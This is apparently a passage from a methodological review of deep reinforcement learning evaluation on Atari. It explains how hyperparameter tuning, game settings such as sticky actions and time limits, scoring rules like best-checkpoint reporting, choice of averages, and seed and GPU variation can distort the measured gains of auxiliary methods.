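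In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn only from recorded data. Scores varied more across settings than across random seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after outlying settings were removed. Among the best quarter of settings, though, the two sources of variation were about equal. Tuning therefore does find better settings, but the winner among them may owe most of its lead to luck. The results could differ for agents that collect their own data, since a bad setting also affects what they collect.

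### Which settings transfer

Tuning every agent from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse settings from earlier work. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested when this is safe. They varied 12 hyperparameters, one at a time, in two agents built for Atari 100k: DER and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN. They used 26 games with five seeds each. They trained the agents for 100,000 steps and, with a smaller selection of values, for 40 million frames, 100 times as long. The study took about 108,000 runs.

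To summarise the results, they devised a score called Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC). A low score means that the values of a hyperparameter keep the same ranking when the conditions change, and a high one means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning. The calculation has three steps:

1. Under each condition, rank the values by performance. Values whose uncertainty ranges overlap share an averaged rank.
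2. For each value, subtract its best rank under any condition from its worst, then divide by the number of values minus one.
3. Average the results over all the values.

As an example, the two groups in the invented case could try three weights λ for the auxiliary loss. Without the method, C51 scores 1.50 and Rainbow scores 2.10, each accurate to within 0.04.

| λ | C51 with the method | Rank | Rainbow with the method | Rank | Change in rank, divided by 2 |
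|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 2 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1 | 2.15 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 3 | 2.13 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

On Rainbow, the ranges for λ = 1 and λ = 10 overlap, so the two values share second and third place. The THC score is 0.50, the average of the last column.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that good settings mostly transferred between the two agents. Every THC score for that comparison was below 0.5, and scores tended to be lower for the shorter training length. After 40 million frames, the least consistent settings were batch size and the number of real rewards in the target.

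This result is weaker than it first appears. With two agents and five values, a complete reversal of the ranking gives a THC score of only 0.6, and two unrelated rankings give 0.4 on average, so a score just below 0.5 is no sign of agreement. Very low scores are also ambiguous, because if the runs are so noisy that all the ranges overlap, every value gets the same rank and the score is 0. DER and DrQ(ε) are also unusually similar, with the same default batch size, learning rate, update frequency and return length.

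Settings mostly failed to transfer between training lengths, and here the individual results are more convincing than the THC scores:

| Setting | At 100,000 steps | At 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between updates | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 is much better than 1 |
| Real rewards in the target | About 10 is best | Fewer is better, as low as 1 for DER |
| Stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser | Below 0.00015 is best | 0.015 is best |
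| Width of the image-processing layers | A quarter of the usual width is worst | A quarter of the usual width is best |
| Layer normalisation in the final layers | Worse than none | Best option |

The effect of Adam's constant is surprising, since it mainly prevents division by very small numbers and few researchers would think to tune it. The first two rows are consistent with the changes van Hasselt and colleagues made when they adapted Rainbow in the other direction, from long training to short.

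THC scores were highest across games, partly because the difference between the best and worst rank tends to grow when the comparison covers 26 games instead of two agents. But some reversals were extreme. After 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was best for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and worst on almost all the other games. On Gopher, switching DER from ten-step to one-step returns raised its score about 28-fold. Researchers commonly tune on three to five games and then test on the full set, which Obando-Ceron and colleagues warn may not be rigorous enough.

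### Carrying an auxiliary loss from C51 to Rainbow

In the example with three weights, a team that tunes λ on C51 chooses 1. If it uses that value on Rainbow too, it measures gains of 0.30 on C51 and 0.05 on Rainbow, an interaction of −0.25, as in the original invented case. If it tunes λ on each agent, it chooses 0.1 for Rainbow and measures a gain of 0.25. The interaction shrinks to −0.05, so four fifths of the apparent difference between the agents came from using C51's λ on Rainbow.

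Obando-Ceron and colleagues did not test the weight of an auxiliary loss, so their results don't show how often this happens, but they do give some reason for caution. In long training, the number of real rewards in the target was one of the two least consistent settings between their agents, and C51 and Rainbow also differ in this setting. MICo's designers chose weights of 0.5 for some base agents and 0.01 for others. A weight from C51 is a sensible starting point for Rainbow on the same games and training length, but a team should try values well above and below it before concluding that the method doesn't suit Rainbow. If the training length changes as well, the C51 weight is little better than a guess.

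The bias can also work against the new method. A team that develops its loss on Rainbow and later tests it on C51 without retuning will tend to underestimate the gain on C51. Readers need to know which base agent the researchers used during development to tell whether an untuned comparison overestimates or underestimates the gain.

### Inherited settings

The approach that requires the least tuning is to keep the base agent's published settings and tune only the settings the new method adds. It works best when somebody has already tuned the base agent well for the same games, training length and code. The baseline then performs close to its best, while the new method runs with settings chosen for the agent without it, so any measured gain is probably an underestimate.

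The rule fails when conditions have changed since the original tuning, as they had for Rainbow at 100,000 steps. Omi and colleagues found a similar problem in learning from recorded data. They ran the original code for five algorithms, using each one's published tuning advice or the settings for the most similar task, and compared the results with versions they tuned themselves on 49 datasets. Tuning raised the scores substantially and moved IQL ahead of BCQ.

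Using identical settings in both arms can also bias a comparison. If the settings in Schwarzer and colleagues' experiment suited their agent better with SPR than without it, the comparison favoured SPR. Tuning the control's learning rate, for example, might have reduced the gain.

### Equal numbers of trials

Another option is to let every method try the same number of settings. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) did this in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, which compares five ways to use an existing hand-built controller to help an agent learn. They gave each method, including their own, EDGE, 30 trials per task on the same base agent, SAC. In the final phase they used 100 seeds per method on three tasks and 50 on the fourth. No method won on every task, and EDGE didn't have the highest score on any of them.

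With the same number of tuning trials, each method has about the same number of chances to score well by luck. The rule also appeals largely because it is easy to state and check. The main difficulty is that a new method usually has extra settings. EDGE had 14 to search, while the other methods had 10 or 11. With two values per setting, 14 settings allow 16,384 combinations and 10 allow 1,024, so 30 trials cover a much smaller share of EDGE's combinations. Berthelot and colleagues argue that this put EDGE at a disadvantage and that its scores are a lower bound on what a fuller search would find.

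Extra settings can plausibly handicap a method in a small search, but with more trials they can become an advantage because they give the method more ways to adapt to a task. If the weight of an auxiliary loss can be set to zero, the search includes the control as one of its options. With enough trials, it should find something at least as good as the control, even if the loss helps only at a lucky or very specific weight.

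The range of the search matters as much as the number of trials. A team knows roughly where its own method works, and may give a less familiar baseline a range that misses its best values. Omi and colleagues checked for this by counting how often a trial had at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range, then comparing the rate for the best 10% of trials with the rate for all trials. If the best trials had clustered near the edges, better values might have lain outside the range. The two rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points for the median algorithm. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for CQL.

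### Equal computation

Thirty tuning trials take longer with a slow method than with a fast one. A run takes 4.6 hours with the SPR loss and 2.1 hours for the control without it, so a team with 92 hours could try 20 settings with the loss or 43 without it. Comparing methods at equal tuning time matters to someone who wants the best agent from a fixed amount of hardware, and it can reverse a small gain.

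The same reasoning applies to computation within a run. Atari 100k gives every agent the same amount of experience but doesn't limit computation. SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated steps, while DER replayed 3.2 million stored ones. By Kaiser and colleagues' timings, SimPLe's simulator took about 32 milliseconds per step on a GPU, or about 135 hours in total. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave Rainbow more computation than its published settings allow, but still less than SimPLe used.

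If each method gets the same computing time for tuning, the number of trials it gets depends on hardware and programming. A faster implementation of the same loss would get more trials. Counting network updates avoids that problem but treats an update to a small network as equal to an update to a large one, which takes more computation. Equal computation also gives more trials to the method that needs less computation per trial, and so more chances of a lucky score, which makes fresh runs of the chosen setting essential.

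### Performance against tuning budget

A team can show how each method's best score rises with the number of trials, instead of choosing one budget. If it has already completed a random search, it can estimate the whole curve without more training. Suppose four settings scored 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.1. A team that tried one at random would get 1.80 on average. Two settings can be chosen in six ways. The better score is 2.1 in three of those pairs, 1.8 in two and 1.7 in one, for an average of 1.93. A team that tried all four would get 2.1.

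Such curves can reveal that one method is better with few trials and another with many, which a single number would not show. A method whose curve starts high and stays flat needs little tuning. That may be more useful than a higher peak to someone who wants to add an auxiliary loss to an agent and can run only five trials.

Omi and colleagues ran up to 200 trials for each algorithm and dataset. In tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot, most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. In tasks with discrete actions, such as Atari games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Finding a strong setting for one algorithm can therefore take fewer trials than establishing which of two algorithms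 is better, and measuring the gain from an auxiliary method requires that kind of comparison.

The best observed score at each point on a budget curve is partly luck, and luck can account for more of it as the number of trials grows. The curve also depends on the search range, since a team can make any method look hard to tune by including enough useless values.

Computing time is the larger obstacle. A comparison of gains on C51 and Rainbow has four arms. With 30 trials per arm, one run per trial and 26 games, tuning takes 3,120 runs. If half of them took 2.1 hours and half 4.6, as in the SPR experiments, the total would be about 10,500 hours on the shorter Atari benchmark alone. Tuning on six games would cut this to about 2,400 hours, and shorter runs would cut it further. But the first shortcut assumes that good settings transfer between games, and the second that they transfer between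 training lengths. Those were the two kinds of transfer that mostly failed in the experiments of Obando-Ceron and colleagues.

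## Game settings and scoring rules

Two groups can use the same code and hyperparameters and still report different gains if they set up the games differently or score training runs by different rules. These choices are not part of the base agent or the auxiliary method, and researchers often leave them at a library's defaults.

### What the agent sees and which actions it has

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and agents usually repeat each action for four frames, which is called frame skipping. The games often drew an object only on every other frame, because old television screens faded slowly enough to hide the flicker. Most set-ups therefore merge the last two of the four frames, keeping the brighter value of each pixel. A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the network takes the last four merged images as input. This is called frame stacking, and the four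 images cover about a quarter of a second of play.

The number of skipped frames also affects how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.99, a reward four seconds away is 60 steps away if each action lasts four frames, and it keeps 55% of its value. If each action lasts eight frames, the same reward is 30 steps away and keeps 74%. Changing the frame skip without adjusting γ therefore changes the agent's goal as well as its reaction time.

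The joystick and button allow 18 actions, but many games treat some of them as the same. In Phoenix, for example, left, up-left and down-left all move the ship left. The ALE can offer either all 18 actions or a minimal set for each game, which has eight actions in Phoenix. The choice could matter a lot for an auxiliary task that predicts the agent's own action from the screens before and after it. With all 18 actions, the task can't be done perfectly in Phoenix, because three joystick positions produce the same movement.

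### Sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so an agent that repeats the same actions from the start of a game gets the same result every time. It can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a deliberately crude program called the Brute, which stores every sequence of actions it has tried and follows the best one so far, with occasional random changes.

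Their remedy was sticky actions. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of starting the new one. With a frame skip of four, the new action starts immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. It has no effect during the whole step only 0.4% of the time. These small delays are enough to ruin a memorised sequence, as the scores after 50 million frames show:

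| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beats DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but loses badly to it on every game with them. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affect only the Brute. That is fair relative to the Brute's drop from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix, but DQN's score on that game also fell, by 11%, and a simpler learning agent in the same test lost 19% on Space Invaders. Some of this may be chance, but changes of that size are as large as many of the gains that papers report for auxiliary methods. A score from a game without sticky actions is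 therefore a poor control for a new method tested with them.

An older way to add randomness is to start each game with up to 30 steps in which the agent does nothing. Gymnasium (a common interface to the games), Dopamine, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 all do this by default. It varies the starting point, but the game is still predictable after that, and in Freeway it has no effect.

### Lives, time limits and clipped rewards

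Many Atari games give the player several lives. Some researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, and others only when the game is over. Suppose the agent loses a life, earns no reward on that step, and estimates that the rest of the game is worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for its last action is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Ending the episode when a life is lost therefore teaches the agent much more directly that losing a life is bad. Machado and colleagues advise against doing this because it uses information specific to some games, and because other researchers had found that it can lower scores.

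Castro lists the main libraries' defaults: losing a life does not end an episode in Dopamine or Gymnasium, but it does in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, which also press the fire button at the start of games that wait for it. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that an agent without this help can sit idle for long periods and fill its replay buffer with useless experience. In many games the player must press the button again after each lost life, so the two settings can affect each other.

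Most set-ups also stop a game after a fixed time, usually 30 minutes (108,000 frames). In an easy game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. This is why PPO's Atlantis score more than doubled without the limit in the experiments of Hundal and colleagues. If all the good agents reach the limit, their scores are nearly the same, and the remaining differences have little to do with the algorithms.

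Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of the limit on two agents, Rainbow and a version they call Rainbow-IQN, in which IQN replaces C51. They let the agents play without a limit and also recorded the score at five and 30 minutes, so each agent's three scores come from the same training. Their scale puts random play at 0% and the human world record at 100%:

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
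|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 14.86% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 17.09% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% | 24.54% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN's mean score is 3.1 points higher than Rainbow's with a 30-minute limit and 6.4 points higher without one. Asteroids alone may explain nearly all of the increase in its lead, because Rainbow-IQN learned to play it forever and Rainbow did not. Toromanoff and colleagues count endless games as 200% of the world record, which adds 3.4 points to the mean over 58 games. The lead in the median grew much less, from 0.20 to 0.30 points.

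Agents in the DQN family also usually train on clipped rewards. Clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1, so that one learning rate can suit games whose points differ widely. The reported score still uses the unclipped points. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes in Bowling. A perfect game gives a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent collects more clipped reward by knocking the pins down one at a time.

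Discounting also makes the agent's training objective differ from the score researchers report. At γ = 0.99, a reward 460 steps away, or about half a minute, keeps 1% of its value in training but counts in full towards the score. Castro asks researchers to state the discount factors they use for training and for scoring; the scoring factor is normally 1 on Atari. An auxiliary method can therefore make an agent better at its training objective without raising its score, or the reverse.

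### How much the settings matter for DQN

Castro varied four of these settings for DQN: the frame skip, the number of stacked frames, the action set (minimal or full), and whether losing a life ends an episode. He used the Dopamine library and ran each game five times, on five games that other researchers had chosen to predict performance on the full set. Each setting greatly affected scores in at least some games. He presents the results as learning curves and doesn't recommend particular values, since his point is that researchers need to state the values they use.

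These experiments show that settings change DQN's score, but not whether they change the gain from an auxiliary method, because no arm used one. The gain would stay the same if a setting changed the scores with and without the method equally, but it is safest not to assume this, because some settings directly affect what the agent learns from an auxiliary loss. MICo, for example, sets the distance between two situations partly by the difference between their rewards. With clipped rewards, that difference would be zero for rewards of 1 and 1,000.

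### Two proposed standards

Machado and colleagues proposed a common set of rules so that groups could compare results without rerunning each other's agents. Toromanoff and colleagues extended these rules into a standard called SABER, mainly by removing the time limit. SABER still ends a game after five minutes without any reward, because a bug in the emulator sometimes freezes Battle Zone.

| Setting | Machado and colleagues | SABER | Usual default in 2025 |
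|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repeating the last action | 25% | 25% | 25% in the ALE, though users can turn it off |
| Losing a life ends a training episode | No | No | Depends on the library |
| Actions | All 18 | All 18 | Minimal set for each game |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 100 hours | 30 minutes |
| Score | Average of the last 100 training episodes | The same | None |

Sticky actions are the most widely adopted part of these standards. The ALE now has them on by default, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) used them in its comparison of agents on Atari 200M. Most libraries don't follow the advice on action sets, and the usual time limit matches neither standard. The description "tested on the ALE with default settings" is therefore incomplete without the library and version.

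Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, except that they kept a 30-minute limit. Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.20% on the world-record scale, while the retrained agent's median was 2.61%. This drop of 1.6 percentage points is nearly as large as Rainbow's 1.8-point lead over DQN under the same rules.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the game settings. Toromanoff and colleagues used their own code and trained only once on most games. They also scored the agent as it trained, whereas the original Rainbow paper reported the best version of the agent found during training. This difference in scoring could account for much of the drop.

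### From a training run to a score

A training run produces a long series of game scores, which usually rise but can also fall. Researchers have several ways to reduce them to one number:

- Average the last episodes of training, with learning and exploration still switched on.
- Stop training and let the final agent play a separate set of evaluation games.
- Evaluate the agent at regular intervals during training and report the best result (the best checkpoint).
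- Train several times and report the best run, or the best of several hyperparameter settings.

The first two rules usually give similar results, though they can favour different agents. Training scores include the agent's exploration, so an agent that takes many random actions will score lower than it would in a separate evaluation. C51 explores through occasional random actions and the full Rainbow through learned noise in its network, so exploration could lower one agent's training score more than the other's.

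Reporting the best checkpoint hides instability. In an example from Machado and colleagues, a simple agent playing the game Centipede reaches a high score early in training and then loses most of it, while DQN peaks much lower but holds its level better. Both the best checkpoint and an average over all of training would favour the simple agent. Machado and colleagues prefer to average the last 100 episodes, partly because this would reveal the drop.

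### Why the highest of several evaluations is too high

Reporting the best checkpoint also biases the score upward, even if the agent doesn't change during training. Suppose an agent's true score stays at 0.20, but each evaluation covers so few games that it gives 0.15 or 0.25 with equal probability.

1. With one evaluation, the average result is 0.20, which is correct.
2. With two evaluations, there are four equally likely outcomes. The higher score is 0.15 only if both are low, and 0.25 in the other three cases. The average reported score is (0.15 + 3 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.225.
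3. With ten evaluations, the highest is 0.15 only if all ten are low, which happens about once in a thousand times. The average reported score is almost exactly 0.25.

The reported score is now 25% too high because the rule discards every low result, so bad luck can no longer lower it. The same effect makes the best-scoring of several equally good hyperparameter settings look better than it is, but here it occurs within a single run.

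A fresh evaluation of the chosen checkpoint removes the bias, as it does with tuning. The new result still measures something different from performance at the end of training, because an agent's true performance rises and falls during training.

Using the same rule for both arms can still bias the comparison. Suppose the control arm also has a true score of 0.20, but its evaluations vary less and give 0.18 or 0.22. The highest of ten evaluations will be about 0.22, against 0.25 for the arm with the auxiliary method. The group would report a gain of 0.03 even though the method only made the scores noisier.

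### Rescoring CURL

The published comparison between CURL and DER on Atari 100k is a clear case of this bias. Srinivas and colleagues took DER's scores from the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues, but for CURL they evaluated each run ten times during training and reported the maximum, as Agarwal and colleagues discovered.

Agarwal and colleagues trained CURL, DER and several other agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. They scored every run by its average score over 100 evaluation episodes after training. They also scored their DER runs using CURL's scoring rule.

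| Agent and scoring rule | Median |
|---|---|
| CURL, published (best of ten evaluations) | 0.175 |
| DER, published | 0.161 |
| CURL, end of training (read from a chart) | about 0.10 |
| DER, end of training (read from a chart) | about 0.19 |
| DER, best of ten evaluations | Far above 0.175 |

DER clearly outperforms CURL when both agents are scored by the same rule, whichever rule is used. CURL's published lead of 1.4 percentage points becomes a deficit of about nine points when both are scored at the end of training.

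In this experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used their own reimplementation of DER, with ten-step returns, which may be part of why it scored above the published 0.161. That choice doesn't affect the drop in CURL's score, because they ran CURL using the code Srinivas and colleagues released.

The scoring rule probably also contributed to the large gap on Battle Zone between the CURL scores of Srinivas and colleagues and those of Li and colleagues. If each original score was the highest of ten evaluations, the whole set would be too high.

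Li and colleagues had also found that CURL's contrastive loss lowered DER's scores on Atari. The two studies used different code, games and summary scores, so their agreement is good evidence that the published gain on Atari was not real. The Atari results are weak evidence about CURL on simulated robots, where the contrastive loss did help an agent that used no crops.

Earlier papers had listed different scores for SimPLe, so Srinivas and colleagues also favoured this baseline by taking its best published score for each game. This gave SimPLe a median of 14.4% and a mean of 44.3%, compared with 9.8% and 36.5% for its first version. Part of the increase is real, because SimPLe's designers had improved it, but the combined scores may not all come from a single agent.

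### Choosing the best setting for each game

SUNRISE, another method built on DER, combines several copies of an agent. Its designers tried eight hyperparameter settings on each Atari game, with three runs per setting, and reported the best setting for each game. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much this rule could raise scores by applying it to DER with a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect, so any difference in scores between the eight settings was due to chance.

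DER's scores rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's published improvement over it. Some of that improvement may still be real, since some of SUNRISE's settings probably did suit some games better than others. But the original comparison used only one setting for DER, so the published scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much came from having eight tries.

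Choosing a separate setting for each game adds more bias than choosing one setting for all games. If a group picks one setting by its average score over 26 games, lucky scores on some games tend to offset unlucky scores on others. If it picks a setting for each game, the choice favors lucky scores on every game, so the luck doesn't average out.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that when a paper reports the best of eight runs, the algorithm under test is "train eight agents and keep the best". They are answering the defence that a user who wants a good Atari player could do the same. One round of this procedure gives only one score, so the researcher has to repeat it several times. A fair control would also get eight attempts.

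### Random actions during evaluation

Agents often take a few random actions even during evaluation. The released code for DrQ, which trains on randomly shifted images with no auxiliary loss, makes 5% of evaluation actions random. The usual rate in the Dopamine library is 0.1%. In a full 30-minute game of 27,000 agent steps, DrQ would take about 1,350 random actions, while an agent with the usual rate would take about 27.

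Agarwal and colleagues tested a second version of DrQ, called DrQ(ε), with the usual rate of 0.1% random actions during evaluation. They treat it as a separate agent in their results. In training, its share of random actions falls to 1% instead of 10%. DrQ and DrQ(ε) therefore differ in both a scoring rule and a training setting, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference in their scores.

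Random actions can lower or raise an agent's score, depending on the game. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of the pyramid. In other games, a random action can free an agent that is stuck, for example by pressing the button that starts the next ball. Machado and colleagues note that on Atari, agents that take a small share of random actions tend to do better than agents that take none. Researchers can measure the effect without retraining by evaluating the same trained network at two rates of random actions.

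DrQ was the best earlier method that Schwarzer and colleagues cited as a comparison for SPR, and the alternative to CURL that used only data augmentation. An untested difference in DrQ's evaluation settings therefore affects the published margins between DrQ and both SPR and CURL.

### Training length

Most papers train agents for either 400,000 or 200 million frames, but Castro also lists studies that used 4 million, 40 million and 100 million. He suspects limits on computing power explain most of these choices. The length of training should depend on the research question, since a method can help at one point in training and not at another.

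Suppose an auxiliary method helps an agent learn faster but not reach a higher final level. After 10 million frames, the control scores 0.40 and the agent with the method scores 0.60. After 200 million frames, both score 1.50. A group that stops at 10 million frames would correctly report a gain of 50%, and a group that stops at 200 million would correctly report no gain. If C51 and Rainbow learn at different speeds, the same effect could look like an interaction between the method and the base agent, because a comparison at 10 million frames would measure one agent early in its learning and the other closer to its final level.

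Machado and colleagues recommend reporting scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This requires no extra training, and it lets a group that can train for only 10 million frames compare its results with those of a longer study. Reporting at several lengths works less well for agents tuned to a particular length. DER's settings suit 100,000 steps, so its later scores may reflect the settings more than the method. "Bigger, Better, Faster" nevertheless trains its agent, BBF, for longer than the 100,000 steps of its main benchmark, to check that it keeps improving.

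### Choice of games

A full run of Atari 200M on 57 games takes about a year on a single GPU, so many groups use fewer games. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of games, using five runs per game and the interquartile mean. The ranking of the two agents changed with the subset, even though Rainbow is clearly better over the full set. Auxiliary methods usually make a much smaller difference, so their rankings may be even more sensitive to the choice of games.

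The choice of games could also affect a comparison of C51 and Rainbow. Testing mostly on the eight games where C51 beat Rainbow in the results of Fedus and colleagues would suggest that C51 is the better agent and that the multi-horizon task helps Rainbow in almost every game.

Choosing games after seeing some results is worse than choosing them arbitrarily. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN once on every game, then picked 14 games for a test with five runs each, giving priority to those where the two agents' first scores differed most. Some of those differences would have been due to luck, which carried over into the final comparison if the first run counted as one of the five. The researchers were open about the selection and left out the games they used for tuning, but the 14 games are not a fair sample for estimating the size of Rainbow-IQN's lead.

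Machado et al. and Castro both recommend tuning on one set of games and testing on another. The original ALE researchers did this with five training games, but Castro reports that the practice has become less common. Comparing gains also requires testing both base agents on the same games. If two published papers both list their scores for each game, other researchers can recalculate the gains on the games the papers share.

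### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The choice of average can change the ranking, even with the same scores on the same games. In Srinivas and colleagues' results, CURL has a higher median than SimPLe (17.5% against 14.4%) but a lower mean (38.1% against 44.3%).

SimPLe's higher mean depends on one game, Crazy Climber, where it scored 62,584, or 207% on the human-normalised scale, while CURL scored 5%. Over the other 25 games, the mean is 37.8% for SimPLe and 39.4% for CURL, so CURL would lead on both measures if Crazy Climber were excluded.

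The median has the opposite weakness, because most scores have little effect on it. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th ranked scores. These are Ms Pac-Man (17.4%) and Hero (17.6%) for CURL, and Ms Pac-Man (13.5%) and Frostbite (18.8%) for DER. If CURL had scored zero on all 12 lower-ranked games, its median would still have been 17.5%. An auxiliary method could therefore improve an agent on most games without changing the median.

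Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. It discards the top and bottom quarters of all run scores, so a single extreme game has little influence, but it still uses half of the data. On Atari 200M, two of the agents they compared score above 50 on James Bond, where the human reference is 1. Over 55 games, that result adds about 0.9 to each agent's mean but is excluded from the interquartile mean.

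The interquartile mean also does not reflect progress on the hardest games if their scores stay in the bottom quarter. For readers who need to measure this progress, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as human performance. With a target of 1, a run that scores 0.3 has a gap of 0.7, and any run above 1 has a gap of zero. On Atari 200M, the agents rank differently under these measures.

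The choice between mean and median scores can also affect whether two components seem to interact. In the experiment by Schwarzer and colleagues, augmentation left SPR's gain in mean score almost unchanged but cut its gain in median score by a third.

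## Random variation between training runs

Two teams can use the same code, hyperparameters, game settings and scoring rule and still report different gains, because each score is an average over a few training runs and results vary from run to run. This variation has an even larger effect on the difference between the gains on two base agents than on either gain alone.

### Sources of randomness in training

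An agent like DQN starts from random network weights, takes random actions to explore, and draws random batches from its replay buffer. The game adds more randomness through sticky actions or idle steps at the start. The graphics processor (GPU) is a less obvious source, because it adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one run to the next. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order can slightly change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

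A rounding difference this small can eventually change which of two actions with nearly equal values the agent selects. The other action leads to a different screen, so the replay buffer fills with different experience and the two runs diverge.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each source contributes. They wrote a version of DQN that controls all of them, so that repeated runs end with identical weights. Then they let one source vary at a time and trained five agents on Breakout for 20 million steps each:

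| What varied | Average final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Batches from the replay buffer | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the exact order of the rows is uncertain. The percentage for sticky actions is high mainly because scores were low in that version of the game. Even so, GPU rounding alone produced a 12% spread between agents with the same code, seeds and machine.

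### Fixing the seed

A seed is a number that sets the starting point of a random-number generator, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. Researchers sometimes fix the seeds to make results reproducible, but this doesn't control the order of additions on a GPU. Even the fully controlled program of Nagarajan and colleagues produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different GPU and different software versions.

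Agarwal and colleagues tested how much the random seed determines a run's result in ordinary research code. They trained DER 100 times on the Atari 100k games, then trained it 100 more times with the same seeds. The correlation between the results of runs that shared a seed was quite small, so a seed that produced a good result the first time was not much more likely than the others to do so again.

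A perfectly repeatable result can still be misleading. The fully controlled DQN scored 146.7 on Breakout every time, but that was higher than the average in every other row of the table, so a team that published it would overstate what DQN usually scores. Fixed seeds are useful for finding bugs, but they don't show how an agent would do with other seeds.

### Variation within one trained agent

A trained agent's score also varies from one episode (one play of the game) to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three agents with ten seeds each on five Atari games, then recorded 100 episodes from every trained agent. On Q\*bert, the scores of the agent A2C formed two clusters, and its average of 2,425 fell between them, where scores were rarest. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers combined the scores from all ten seeds. Reporting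 only an average with an error bar would not show either pattern.

Testing a trained agent on more episodes measures its performance more precisely, but doesn't show how the next training run will turn out. Episodes from the same run are related observations, and counting them as independent is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a 2026 guide, describes this mistake and advises researchers to reduce each run to one number before calculating anything else.

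For example, suppose true performance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the episodes of one trained agent vary with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of an average over n runs with m episodes each is

√(0.10²/n + 0.30²/(n·m))

With five runs of 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.047. Playing 1,000 episodes per run would lower it only to 0.045, while doubling the number of runs would lower it to 0.033. A team that treated its 500 episodes as independent would report about 0.014, less than a third of the correct figure.

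### The 100-run study

Agarwal and colleagues studied how much published Atari 100k results depended on luck. Most earlier papers on the benchmark had used three or five runs per game. Their study, which also produced the rescored CURL results, used 100 runs per game for six agents: DER, OTRainbow (the other retuned Rainbow), CURL, SPR and two versions of DrQ. Another 100 runs per game for DER brought the total to 18,200 runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

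The researchers used the 100 runs to simulate smaller studies. For a five-run study, they drew five of an agent's runs at random, calculated the median score over the games, and repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of these medians shows how much the published median could have changed if the same team had trained its agents again.

Results varied widely between repetitions, and some published medians were far above or below what a typical repetition would give. OTRainbow had a higher published median than DER, but the 100-run results suggest that DER may be the better agent. This reversal could be due to luck or to differences in implementation, because Agarwal and colleagues used their own versions of both agents.

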